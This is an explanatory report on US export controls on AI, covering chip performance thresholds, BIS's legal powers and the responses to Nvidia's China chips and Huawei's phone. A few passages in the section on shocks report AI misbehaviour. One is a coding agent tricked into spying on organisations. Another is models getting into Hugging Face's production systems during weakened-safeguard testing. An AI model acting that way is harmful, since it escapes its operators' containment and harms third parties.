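# How export controls on AI respond to sudden shocks

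## What are export controls on AI, and what can shock them?

Export controls are laws that limit which goods, software and know-how may leave a country, who may receive them and for what purpose. Governments have long used them for weapons and for dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. Since October 2022 the United States has also applied them to artificial intelligence (AI), chiefly by restricting China's access to the chips used to train and run AI models and to the machines that make those chips.

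The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs US export controls on civilian and dual-use items under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Its basic instrument is the export licence, which permits one particular export and which BIS may grant, refuse or grant with conditions. Exports that need a licence are therefore not banned outright, and how many go ahead depends on how officials treat applications. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved applications for certain chips bound for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Those chips still needed a licence, but applications were more likely to be approved.

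Officials write export controls on AI to fit current technology and politics, and revising them usually takes months. A shock is an abrupt event that changes what a control can deny, or to whom, faster than officials can revise it. How much damage the shock does depends a good deal on how the regulator defined the control.

### Three ways to draw a control

An export control can apply to an item, an end use or an end user. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) issued a rule on 7 October 2022 that contained all three kinds of control.

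Item controls apply to products on the Commerce Control List, which describes them by their technical properties. The October rule added entries for advanced chips (3A090) and for computers that contain them (4A090). To find out whether a chip needs a licence for China, an exporter compares its specifications with the entry, regardless of what the customer plans to do with it.

An end-use control depends on how an item will be used. Under the October rule, an exporter needed a licence for certain items if it had "knowledge" that they would go into a supercomputer in China. The requirement was wider for Chinese factories that make advanced chips, covering any item subject to the EAR, however ordinary.

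End-user controls apply to named organisations. Exporters need a licence to send controlled items to any foreign organisation on the Entity List. A committee of officials from several departments adds organisations to the list by majority vote and removes them only by unanimous vote. In October 2022 BIS tightened the terms for 28 Chinese organisations already on the list, including seven national supercomputing centres and the AI firms SenseTime and Megvii.

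Technical progress can make a list entry outdated, and a buyer on the Entity List can set up a company that is not on it. End-use controls depend on what the exporter knows. BIS regarded this as a serious weakness in China's case, arguing that the Chinese policy of "military-civil fusion", which mixes civilian and defence industry, makes it harder to tell which items serve a forbidden purpose. BIS expected its new list-based requirements for chips and computers to bring about 1,600 extra licence applications a year, and the supercomputer end-use rule to bring five.

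### What falls under control in AI

BIS designed the October 2022 rule to restrict China's access to advanced computing for military modernisation, including nuclear weapons development, and for intelligence and surveillance. It also wanted to limit China's ability to make advanced chips itself, so the rule covered chip-making equipment as well as chips. The controls included related software and "technology", the regulations' word for know-how such as designs and production methods. "US persons" needed a licence to support advanced chip production in China, even if the equipment they serviced fell outside the EAR.

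In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its export controls to more equipment and to certain high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to an AI processor. It also clarified how the controls apply to some software keys, which unlock programs that a customer already has.

Rented computing power stayed outside the controls for much longer. A customer who uses a chip over a network receives no hardware, and BIS said in a 2009 advisory opinion, which it reaffirmed in 2014, that supplying computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the EAR. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces that position up to November 2026, when BIS narrowed it by requiring a licence for chips going to data centres that supply large amounts of computing to Chinese companies.

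Controls on models themselves have been the least settled. The regulations included a control on model weights, the learned numbers that make up a working model, from January 2025 until November 2026. In June 2026, the Commerce Department required the AI developer Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to foreigners. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) warned that treating models as controlled technology could set a precedent affecting far more than one or two developers.

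Export controls on AI still centre on chips because chips are the easiest part of AI to police. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual reasons. Large training runs need physical sites that use a lot of power, so outsiders can detect them. Sellers can refuse to supply chips. Computing power also comes in countable units, unlike data or ideas.

### Measuring a chip

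A list of chips needs a number to sort them by. Since the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which revised the original thresholds, the main one has been total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation computes D = A × B + C, a step that neural networks repeat many times. The 2 is there because data sheets count the multiplication and the addition separately, so 2 × MacTOPS usually matches the chip's advertised speed. Multiplying by bit length makes fast, low-precision arithmetic comparable with slower, higher-precision arithmetic. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

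Take the H100, an AI chip from the American company Nvidia. The product page from NVIDIA lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second. That is not the number to use. A footnote in the data sheet from NVIDIA explains that the figure assumes sparsity, a technique that speeds up calculations in which many values are zero, and that the speed without it is half as high. The rule counts only the speed without sparsity. The H100 therefore performs 1,979 trillion operations per second for this purpose, and

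TPP = 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The threshold in the 2023 rule is 4,800, so the H100 exceeds it more than three times over. (The 16-bit figures give the same TPP, since the chip runs half as fast on numbers twice as long.)

If the controls used TPP alone, companies could avoid them by selling many small chips in place of one big one. Baker McKenzie describes the second measure, performance density, as a response to that workaround. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic in square millimetres, counting only logic made with the non-planar transistors of advanced processes. NVIDIA (2022) gives the H100 an area of 814 square millimetres, which works out to a density of about 19.4. Under the 2023 rule, a chip with a TPP of only 1,600 falls into the top tier of control if its density is 5.92 or more, and a lower tier covers somewhat weaker chips meant for data centres.

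Suppose a designer cut the H100 into four equal chips. Each would have a TPP of about 3,960, which is under 4,800, but its density would still be 19.4, so it would still need a licence. To get under the floor of 1,600, the designer would have to cut the H100 into ten chips of about 1,580 each. A customer would then have to wire together ten times as many chips for the same nominal power.

The same unit now applies to whole data centres. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the November 2026 requirement begins above 12,000,000 TPP, or roughly 758 H100s.

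### Exports without a border, and goods made abroad

The legal definition of an export, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export*, includes releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States. The regulations treat this "deemed export" as an export to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. The Bureau's *Deemed Exports* lists universities and research institutions among the typical license applicants. People with US citizenship, permanent residence or protected status, such as refugees, are exempt.

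Sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export, known as a deemed export. According to the University of Pittsburgh's guidance, *Export (EAR 734.2(b)(1) and ITAR 120.17)*, a foreign colleague in the United States may operate EAR-controlled equipment without a licence but may need one to receive the technology or source code behind it. BIS exempted deemed exports from its new chip licence requirement in October 2022, but the June 2026 directive to Anthropic covered foreign nationals living in the United States. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts that the company could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched the models off for everyone.

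US export controls can also apply to goods made abroad. Nvidia designs the H100, but the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the processor, so chips can be shipped from Taiwan to China without passing through the United States. The foreign direct product rules determine whether an item produced abroad is subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), according to a 2022 Federal Register notice.

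The version for advanced computing that BIS wrote in October 2022 has two tests. First, the product must reach the listed performance and must either be the direct product of specified US software or technology or come from a plant with a major component that is itself such a product. Second, the seller must know that the product is going to China, though BIS later widened this destination test to the whole world. A Taiwanese company selling to a Chinese one needs a US licence if the sale meets both tests. BIS said it wrote the rule this broadly because many supercomputer parts rely on US technology but are made in other countries, so ordinary controls would have missed them.

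Sanctions overlap with export controls, but export controls restrict particular items depending on where they are going, while sanctions target a person, company or country. Sanctions can cut off nearly all dealings with the target, including bank transfers, whatever the goods. In the United States, the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers them. The Entity List resembles a sanctions list because it consists of names, but a listing creates a licence requirement for items under the EAR and does not freeze anyone's money. BIS brought the two systems closer together in September 2025, when it adopted an "Affiliates Rule" modelled on OFAC practice, according to Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year, Effective November 10* (2025). The rule extended restrictions to foreign companies in which listed parties own half or more.

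### Scope and effectiveness

The scope of a control is the set of items, destinations, users and uses it covers on paper. People often argue about scope as though it determined effectiveness, which is how far the control delays or denies a capability to its target in practice.

The control on model weights is a case where only the scope of export controls changed. At the end of the Biden administration, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for chips that also covered the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, 2025). In May, the new administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and 18 months later BIS deleted the entry for weights. Adding and then removing this control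 had little practical effect on who could obtain a model.

An export control can also become less effective without any change to its text. On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights for anyone to download by 27 July. Woodward and Rogoyski report the results of British and American government tests of the model's hacking ability. On a simulated corporate network where a full intrusion took 32 steps, Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models. On a separate test of 41 software vulnerabilities, it never achieved the most severe kind of break-in, which the best closed models achieved about 20 times. A licence requirement on closed American models could therefore still withhold substantial hacking ability after Kimi K3's release, though less than before.

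Export controls can also lose effectiveness gradually, without a shock. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which announced the November 2026 rule, cites advances in cloud computing that had made it "increasingly possible" to use American chips remotely. Ansari argues that the chip controls were fragile from the start. They rely on someone being able to verify how a buyer uses a chip after the sale, detect diversion through third countries, and stop restricted parties from renting equivalent computing power or assembling it from weaker chips, but they provide no means of doing any of this.

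### Three kinds of shock

Abrupt events reach export controls by different routes, and it helps to sort them by what they disturb.

A technical advance changes the value of the controlled item. If a developer finds a way to train the same model with half the computing power, a restricted buyer needs half as many chips, and withholding each chip hinders that buyer less. Ansari counts such efficiency gains, and methods that spread training over many sites, among the main threats to controls on computing power. A domestic advance can have the reverse effect and widen the scope of controls. Anthropic announced in 2026 that an early version of its strongest model had, unaided, found serious security flaws in all the leading operating systems and web browsers, and Woodward and Rogoyski note that this kind of ability reportedly prompted the June directive.

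In a loss of control, the item or the capability reaches someone whom the rules were meant to exclude, as when chips are smuggled or model weights leak. Failed safeguards also count, even when no chips or weights are taken. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to have Chinese state backing had tricked the company's coding agent into spying on about thirty organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the model did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, and that the group needed only access to it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had got into the production systems of another company, Hugging Face, while OpenAI was testing them with reduced safeguards in an environment it thought was sealed. Woodward and Rogoyski attribute this to poor containment by the operators. If they are right, a rule about who may receive a model would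 not have prevented it.

A political rupture changes who may have a technology without changing the technology itself. The Export Compliance Training Institute's *Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule* dates two new foreign direct product rules against Russia and Belarus to 24 February 2022, less than 24 hours after Russian troops crossed into Ukraine. Politics can also loosen a control. BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year in November 2025, six weeks after issuing it, following talks in which China agreed to suspend new restrictions on rare earths.

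These categories overlap. The June 2026 directive, for example, followed both an advance in hacking ability and a known case of misuse. Shocks also differ in how much warning they give, which can affect the response lag, the time between a shock and the first legal change made because of it. For Russia the lag was under a day, which is possible only where an agency has the power to act first and consult afterwards. The Bureau of Industry and Security defended this approach in 2023, after companies complained that the October 2022 rule caused confusion and that longer notice would have helped them comply. It said a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key chip-making equipment and stockpile parts for supercomputers.

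## Which legal powers let a government change its controls at once?

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the general law on federal rulemaking, normally requires a US agency to publish a proposed rule, take public comments and answer them before issuing a final rule. BIS can skip these steps. It can bring a rule into force and take comments afterwards, or write to a single company and require a licence from that moment. After a shock, officials can therefore choose between procedures, and their choice affects whom the controls cover, how soon they apply and which other departments have a say.

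### The ordinary path and the exemption from it

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) still makes some changes more slowly, by proposing them first. Its *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024) proposed new limits on the activities of US persons, so companies could object before anything changed.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2012) gives an idea of how long the whole process takes. BIS published the proposal on 15 July 2011 and received 43 comments, 19 of them on the part that became this rule. It answered those comments, changed the text in several places and published the final version nine months later, on 13 April 2012. It was then still reviewing comments on the rest of the proposal. Other departments normally review changes to the EAR as well.

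Section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, exempts most of what the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does under that Act from the Administrative Procedure Act's sections on rulemaking and judicial review. BIS therefore need not give notice, take comments or wait before a rule takes effect. The section does require the President to notify one Senate committee and one House committee in advance of changes to the Export Administration Regulations and explain them, but it sets no minimum notice period. That duty covers amendments to the regulations, so a letter to one company appears to fall outside it.

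The exemption is much older than the AI controls. The National Academies described the Export Administration Act of 1979 as the only major export control statute that exempted the Commerce Department from judicial review under the APA. In the U.S. Code, the 1979 Act had a paragraph on public participation right after the exemption. The equivalent section of the 2018 Act has no such paragraph.

### Rules that come before the comments

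An interim final rule takes effect first and invites comments afterwards. BIS used one for the October 2022 chip controls, which it issued on 7 October and published in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on 13 October. The controls on chip-making equipment applied from 7 October, the limits on US persons from 12 October and the new foreign direct product rules from 21 October. The whole rule was in force by the time public comments were due on 12 December.

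The Bureau of Industry and Security cited urgency as its reason. It had considered issuing the equipment controls under section 1758 of the 2018 Act, which sets out a procedure for "emerging and foundational technologies", but rejected that option because it would have required a notice and comment period.

An interim final rule can give exporters time to prepare before it takes effect. When the Bureau of Industry and Security revised the chip controls a year later, it published the rule on 25 October 2023, and most of it took effect 23 days later, on 17 November. The bureau accepted comments for another month after that.

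### Letters to one company

An is-informed letter is faster still, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) only has to tell one company what now needs a licence, rather than write a rule for a whole industry. BIS lists nine provisions of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) that allow such notices, most of them tied to a particular danger such as missiles, chemical weapons or military use.

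The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'* contains the provision that mattered most for chips in 2022. It lets BIS require, by letter, a licence for any item if BIS sees an "unacceptable risk" of military use or diversion, even if the exporter knows nothing about the customer's plans. The general prohibition for China covers only listed items, and only where the exporter has "knowledge" that they will serve a military end use. Notice of a licence requirement must come from BIS's Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration, or at that official's direction. BIS can give this notice orally if written notice follows within two working days.

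Nvidia received such a notice on 26 August 2022. According to the company's filing with the US securities regulator, quoted in WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to ‘transition’ operations out of China* (2022), it needed a licence "effective immediately" to export its A100 chip or the forthcoming H100 to China or Russia. The requirement also covered systems containing those chips. ITPro's *US imposes sanctions on Nvidia's chip sales in China* adds that the requirement extended to any future Nvidia chip that matched or beat the A100 in both peak performance and the speed of its connections to other chips. That clause amounted to a technical threshold that applied to a single company.

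The stated reason for the requirement was the risk of military use in China and Russia, finanzen.at (2022) reported, although Nvidia said it had no customers in Russia. Two days before the notice, the company had published a quarterly sales forecast that included about $400 million of business now at risk. Nvidia warned that the requirement might delay its work on the H100 and force it to move some operations out of China, and it asked for exemptions. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million* pointed out that a delay to the H100 would hurt sales of data centre products more widely.

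Investors learned of the letter by 31 August, and Nvidia's shares fell 6.6 per cent in after-hours trading. AMD, an American rival, had also received a letter. On 7 October, six weeks after the notice to Nvidia, BIS issued the general rule, which set published thresholds for every exporter. BIS based the rule on "regional stability" instead of the risk of military use. During those six weeks, a company without a letter could have sold chips comparable to the ones Nvidia could not sell.

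Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023) cites the 2022 letters as an example of BIS acting before a formal policy change, and says the practice is becoming more common. BIS does not always have a general rule ready to follow such a letter. Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* reports that the government told Nvidia on 9 April 2025 that its H20 chip would need a licence for China, and on 14 April that the requirement would last indefinitely. The company faced a charge of $5.5 billion, nearly 14 times the sales at stake in August 2022.

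### Adding a name to the Entity List

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also act against a specific buyer, using the process in its *Procedures for End-User Review Committee*. The committee has members from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury, and any of them can propose a buyer. It votes within 30 days of the chair first circulating the proposal, unless all members agree to postpone. A department that disagrees with the decision can appeal to two higher committees and then to the President.

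A final decision counts as clearance from every department, including any that voted against it, so BIS can publish the listing without the usual interagency review of changes to the EAR. The committee can instead inform a company privately, through an is-informed letter that the chair prepares.

A month is quick for rulemaking, but officials still have to choose to use the power. S&P Global (2026) reported in July that BIS had added nobody to the list since October 2025. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called this the longest gap since 2008.

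### Technologies that are on no list yet

A new technology may not fit any entry on the Commerce Control List. For such cases, section 1758 of the 2018 Act (50 U.S.C. § 4817) requires a standing process in which several departments identify emerging and foundational technologies that are "essential to the national security of the United States". The process must include a notice and comment period. Commerce then sets the controls and may use interim ones, "such as by informing a person that a license is required".

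Lawyers can read this section as a slow power or a fast one. Its controls apply to technology "identified pursuant to" the process with the comment period, which suggests that identification must come first. BIS treated the section as slow in October 2022 and avoided using it. But in June 2026 the Commerce Department cited it as one of two grounds for its immediate letter to Anthropic, as Mayer Brown notes. The section also requires the State Department to propose each identified technology to the relevant international control regimes. If a regime has not adopted it after three years, the US agency may decide whether to keep controlling it unilaterally.

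BIS has an older tool for the same problem, a temporary classification called 0Y521, created by the 2012 rule. The Y stands for a letter from A to E that marks the type of product, so software goes under 0D521. Commerce can give an item this classification if State and Defense agree that it gives the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage, or that foreign policy justifies control. Exporters then need a licence to send the item to any country except Canada, and officials decide applications case by case.

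The classification lasts one year. BIS can extend it twice, by a year each time, if the United States has proposed an international control. The Under Secretary who heads BIS can extend it further by finding that national security or foreign policy warrants it. If BIS neither extends the classification nor moves the item to a permanent entry, the item becomes EAR99, the label for goods that fall under the regulations but are not on a control list. Most EAR99 goods need no licence for most destinations.

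The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used 0Y521 for AI in its *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020). The software lets a user mark objects such as vehicles or houses in aerial images, trains a neural network on the marked samples, and then finds similar objects automatically. The entry was narrow because it covered only programs with all four listed features, including a graphical interface. An official signed the rule on 17 December 2019, and it took effect on publication on 6 January 2020. BIS took comments until 6 March.

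The government planned to propose the software to the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international export control regime. BIS extended the classification in 2021 and again in 2022, for another year (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022). *Items Classified Under ECCNS 0A521, 0B521, 0C521, 0D521 and 0E521* (Bureau of Industry and Security), as it stood in June 2026, still listed 6 January 2023 as the date on which the software would become EAR99. The only other item in the table was an epoxy whose date had passed in 2016, so 0Y521, which was meant to catch new technology early, was little used by then.

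### Who has to agree

The departments of State, Defense and Energy have far more say over a licence than over a letter. Under *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), they may review any licence application. BIS has nine days to act on an application or refer it to them, and they have 30 days to recommend approval or denial. A department that sends no reasoned recommendation in that time counts as having no objection.

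If the departments disagree, the chair of an Operating Committee decides within 14 days. A department that objects then has five days to appeal to a higher committee, which has 11 days to decide by majority vote. If it loses there, it can appeal under the same time limits to a board chaired by the Secretary of Commerce, and if it loses again, it has five days to take the matter to the President. The full process adds up to 90 days, the formal limit for deciding an application or referring it to the President. The wait can be longer because the limit excludes time spent on certain checks on the buyer, questions to the applicant and consultations with other governments.

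Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary in charge of BIS, told a House committee in July 2026 that letters imposing a licence requirement need no formal sign-off from State, Defense and Energy, according to S&P Global. Other departments may still take part, as when the Entity List committee chooses to send a letter. Imposing a licence requirement by letter therefore takes less agreement within the government than settling a disputed application for the licence.

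| Power | Legal basis | Who must agree | Time to take effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed rule, then final rule | 2018 Act; BIS chooses to take comments first | BIS, after interagency review | Nine months in the 2011–12 example |
| Interim final rule | 2018 Act, with the exemption in 50 U.S.C. 4821 | BIS, after interagency review | At once, or within weeks |
| Is-informed letter | Nine provisions of the EAR; 50 U.S.C. 4817 for emerging technology | BIS alone | At once |
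| Entity List addition | EAR, part 744 | Majority of the review committee | Vote within 30 days, then publication |
| 0Y521 classification | EAR, parts 742 and 774 | Commerce, State and Defense | On publication |

BIS can also tighten controls by revoking any existing licence, in whole or in part, without notice.

### Loosening in a hurry

A sudden control often blocks exports that officials did not mean to stop, and sometimes the politics behind it change. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can loosen a rule quickly under the same exemption from notice and comment that lets it tighten one. For example, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the stay of the Affiliates Rule by two months without notice and comment. A stay suspends a rule's effect until a stated date without repealing the rule.

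A non-enforcement announcement takes less work, since the agency only has to declare that it will not punish violations. Commerce did this with the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) cites the department's explanation that the rule "would have stifled American innovation". An unenforced rule stays in place, though, so exporters have to trust that officials will not change their minds.

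If BIS has imposed a control by letter, it can exempt particular people in a later letter, as the Commerce Department did for some users of Anthropic's models two weeks after its first letter. For a wider group, it can issue a general licence, which allows a class of transactions without individual applications. The October 2022 rule included a temporary general licence for limited manufacturing work in China on items for use outside China, to reduce short-term disruption to chip supply chains.

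When BIS publishes a rule, it often adds a savings clause that lets goods already on a ship or plane finish the journey under the old terms. It made a similar allowance for people in October 2022, when it let foreign nationals who already had lawful access to some newly controlled technology keep receiving the same technology without a new licence. A letter includes no such allowance, so a company that receives one while its goods are in transit must stop the transaction until it has a licence.

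Controls are hardest to loosen when they come from the Entity List. Decisions to remove an entry must be unanimous, so one department can block a removal, at least until somebody appeals to a higher committee.

### The argument over private letters

BIS defends acting quickly by arguing that the danger is already present. It justified the October 2022 rule by citing "immediate concerns" about China's intent and ability to use the items, and later pointed to the risk of stockpiling. A lawyer quoted in Export Compliance Daily sees letters as a way for BIS to "get ahead of" its own efforts to regulate emerging technology. A Republican congressman asked Kessler whether Congress should look harder at the agency's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

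The risk of stockpiling is a good reason to impose controls without warning, but a weaker reason to use private letters. An interim final rule can also take effect without warning. Nvidia's letter became public within five days because the company told its investors, and the general rule was still more than five weeks away. Any Chinese buyer who read the news could guess which kinds of chips would be controlled next. The main benefit of a letter is that BIS can name a product before it has worked out how to define the whole class, and without waiting for other departments.

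Critics object first that the standard is not public. The same lawyer complained to Export Compliance Daily that the items in the letters are not on any public control list and that BIS does not treat companies equally. In 2026 Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, made the same complaint about private letters and called for transparent rules that apply to everyone. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts". Just Security warns that one-off directives leave industry and the public "in the dark" about the threat, though it concedes that Commerce may have no other option unless the government will consider broader safety rules for AI.

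The other complaint is that companies have little chance to contest a decision. When BIS intends to refuse a licence application, it gives the company the legal basis in writing and 20 days to respond, and the company can appeal within the agency. Companies have no such right of appeal against an Entity List decision or a 0Y521 classification. Arent Fox's *BIS Publishes Final Regulation Creating 0Y521 ECCNs* reports BIS's response that anyone may ask it to amend a regulation, but raises the question of whether BIS has ever granted such a request.

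The exemption in section 4821 prevents challengers from making the usual claim in court that an agency acted arbitrarily or skipped a required procedure. They can still argue that the agency exceeded the powers Congress gave it. A customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada made that argument against the June 2026 letter, according to Mayer Brown. Mayer Brown also suggests that BIS could use 0Y521 for AI models once it identifies the technical features that concern it. Every developer would then see the same threshold, but Commerce would need State and Defense to agree before acting.

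## What did Washington change after unexpected Chinese advances?

The October 2022 chip controls were based on guesses about how Nvidia and its Chinese customers would respond, and some of those guesses proved wrong within weeks. BIS corrected the largest mistake a year later with new thresholds. Two other surprises, a phone from the Chinese electronics company Huawei and the models of the Chinese AI lab DeepSeek, got far more public attention but led to fewer rule changes.

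### The A800 and the H800

The new list entry in the October 2022 rule covered a chip only if it reached two thresholds at once. eeNews Europe's *Nvidia hobbles A100 chip to meet US export control rules* gives them as 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second (a TPP of 4,800) and 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) for moving data to other chips.

Nvidia's A100 reached both. In November 2022 the company confirmed that it was offering Chinese customers a variant, the A800. The Express Tribune, carrying a Reuters report, took the specifications from a Chinese distributor's website, which listed the link between chips at 400 GB/s instead of 600. Nvidia left the arithmetic alone. Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA A800 PCIe 4.0 GPUs* lists 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second without sparsity, so

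TPP = 624 × 8 = 4,992

which is still above 4,800. Nvidia then did the same to the H100. According to Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, a paper by DeepSeek's own engineers, the resulting H800 had a link of 400 GB/s, down from 900.

| Chip | TPP | Link to other chips | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | Licence needed | Licence needed |
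| A800 | 4,992 | 400 GB/s | Outside the entry | Licence needed |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 GB/s | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 GB/s | Outside the entry | Licence needed |

Officials had assumed that Nvidia would need several years to develop a chip that exceeded one threshold but not the other, according to government sources cited in *DeepSeek*, Gregory Allen's 2025 testimony to a House subcommittee. They knew the rule would block the A100 and the H100, and they inferred that Chinese customers would have to use the V100, a much weaker chip from 2017. But Nvidia builds electrical fuses into its chips so that it can switch off defective parts after manufacture. It made the A800 by blowing fuses in an A100 to slow the link. Allen's longer CSIS report, *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, adds that the H800 required some minor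 re-engineering.

Nvidia may also have had a head start. BIS had already outlined the test, which combined peak performance and link speed, in a letter to the company in August 2022, six weeks before the rule came out. Nvidia told Reuters that the A800 went into production in the third quarter.

The slower link mattered less for training than BIS had hoped. A large model does not fit on one chip, so developers spread it over hundreds or thousands of chips, which have to keep exchanging intermediate results. How much longer the chips wait on a slow link depends on how the developer divides the work. One common method, tensor parallelism, splits single layers of the model across several chips and needs constant exchange between them. DeepSeek trained its V3 model without tensor parallelism. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) also describes a schedule in which the chips calculate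 on one batch of data while they send the results of another, which avoids most of the waiting.

DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has said that Chinese companies need two to four times the computing power to get the same results, which CSIS attributes to their use of H800s. But a company could make up the difference by legally buying more H800s. Journalists at The Information found effectively no demand for large-scale smuggling while the two chips were on sale.

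### The thresholds of October 2023

Former officials told Allen that the administration knew by December 2022 that its policy would not work as intended. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) puts the realisation earlier, a month after the rule. BIS announced the fix on 17 October 2023, about eleven months after the A800 appeared, and the new thresholds took effect a month later. Nvidia disclosed that its sales to China between the end of October 2022 and the end of October 2023 exceeded $9 billion. That figure is best read as an upper limit on A800 and H800 sales, because it includes chips that few people use for AI.

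The Bureau of Industry and Security announced its main fix in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023). It dropped the test based on the speed of a chip's link to other chips. A data-centre chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more now needed a licence however slowly it communicated, and both of Nvidia's China chips exceeded that threshold. The bureau explained that it had learned of chips offering "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to the controlled ones.

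BIS also tried to prevent future workarounds. Besides the density test for groups of small chips, it created a lower tier of data-centre chips, which began at a TPP of 2,400 for chips with a density of at least 1.6 and 1,600 for those with a density of at least 3.2. Exporters could ship these chips to China only after notifying BIS, which then had 25 days to decide whether to require a licence. On the same day, BIS added 13 organisations to the Entity List, consisting of two Chinese designers of AI chips and their subsidiaries, so that foreign factories would need a licence to manufacture for them.

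Nvidia announced three new chips for China in November 2023, as Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) recounts. The most important was the H20, a modified H100 with fewer working cores. RAND puts its computing performance at 6.7 times below the H100's, which implies

TPP ≈ 15,832 / 6.7 ≈ 2,360

The H20's total processing performance is just under the threshold of 2,400. If the chip has the H100's area of 814 square millimetres, its performance density is about 2.9, just under the threshold of 3.2. Nvidia had again designed a chip to fall below the thresholds, but this time it had to give up substantial computing power. Matching an H100's arithmetic speed took one H800 but nearly seven H20s.

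### Huawei's phone

On 29 August 2023, seven weeks before BIS announced those thresholds, Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, had made the phone's processor on a 7-nanometre process. Such labels name generations of manufacturing, and smaller numbers mean finer circuits. Since October 2022, BIS had required licences for any item going to Chinese factories that made logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, so many commentators concluded that the controls had failed.

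Huawei's phone was weaker evidence than it seemed that SMIC had learned to make 7-nanometre chips under the equipment controls. Allen testified that SMIC's Shanghai plant had been making them since July 2021, more than a year before those controls began. The launch did show that SMIC could supply such chips for a mass-market phone.

The equipment rule that BIS issued in its October 2023 package added more types of chip-making machines and extended the licence requirements to 21 more countries under US arms embargoes. BIS was answering comments on the 2022 rule, and officials had known for ten months that the chip thresholds needed work. Huawei's phone may have added urgency, but the only evidence is the timing, and the agency's announcement does not mention the company or the phone.

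BIS also could do little about the phone's chip itself. Huawei and SMIC were both already on the Entity List, and Allen regards SMIC's use of American equipment to make 7-nanometre chips as already illegal. BIS could still influence how many more such chips SMIC would be able to make, but its controls had a gap. It restricted some machines for the whole of China, but others only for particular factories or uses. Allen's industry sources told him that two Chinese firms, SiEn and Pensun, had legally bought etching, deposition and inspection tools by telling American suppliers that they would make only chips less advanced than 14 nanometres. The firms stockpiled some of the tools without ever using them, a strategy one source called "buy everything you can, while you can", and agreed in late 2024 to sell those tools to SMIC.

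BIS tightened the equipment controls again in December 2024, fifteen months after the phone's release. It extended them to machines that serve both old and advanced processes and added 140 Chinese organisations to the Entity List, according to the Congressional Research Service. By then the sale to SMIC was under negotiation, and the parties completed it in early 2025. In May 2025 BIS turned from equipment to finished chips. It concluded that Huawei had developed its Ascend AI chips in violation of US controls and warned that anyone using the chips risked violating them too.

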